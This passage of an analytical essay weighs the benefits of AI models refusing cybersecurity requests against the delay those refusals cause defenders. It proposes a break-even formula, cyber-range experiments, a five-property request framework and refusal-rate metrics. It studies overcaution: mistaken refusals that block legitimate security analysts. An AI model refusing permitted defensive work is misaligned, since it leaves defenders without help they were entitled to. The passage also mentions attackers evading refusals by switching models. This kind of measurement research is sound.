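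In an invented example, suppose refusals slow defenders enough to raise attacks' success rate from 40% to 45%. Refusals would then have to prevent more than 11% of attacks to be worthwhile. If better access for defenders lowered the success rate with refusals to 41%, preventing about 2.5% would be enough. Reducing mistaken refusals therefore makes the remaining ones easier to justify. The formula treats all attacks as equally harmful, so it would understate the value of refusals that prevented a few very damaging attacks.

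Researchers could estimate q and q′ on a cyber range. They would give authorised testers a hosted model with its usual safeguards, the same model without them, or a good open-weight model, and record how long each group takes to reach its goal and how many testers give up. Analysts would investigate the same intrusions with ordinary access, verified access or a model they run themselves. The researchers would have to check the analysts' answers as well as their speed. They would also need to assign participants at random, because teams that already have verified access are likely to be better prepared in other ways.

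The result would depend on which requests were chosen. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging a request by five properties: how directly the answer would contribute to an attack, how much harm that could do, how much it would help a defender, how often legitimate users ask for it, and how technically complex it is. Frequency matters because a model might refuse 90% of requests for a rare kind of test and inconvenience almost nobody, while refusing 5% of questions about suspicious commands could interrupt thousands of investigations.

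Cisco Talos advises security teams to measure their own refusal rates. Because the rate alone is a poor measure of how long refusals delay a response, teams should also record whether the analyst then rephrased the question, used another model or did the work by hand, and how many minutes that took.

A cyber range can't measure s, the share of attacks that never start. Providers have the best evidence, because they can see what an account does after a refusal. They could report how many suspicious users stopped, how many persisted and how many came back under another name. But those who stopped may have moved to an open-weight model, so a provider could mistake a change of tools for a prevented attack. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 between 12 June and 1 July offers a rough natural experiment, since attackers and defenders lost the same model on the same day. However, the interruption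 was short and other models stayed available, so any effect on the number of attacks would be hard to separate from ordinary variation.
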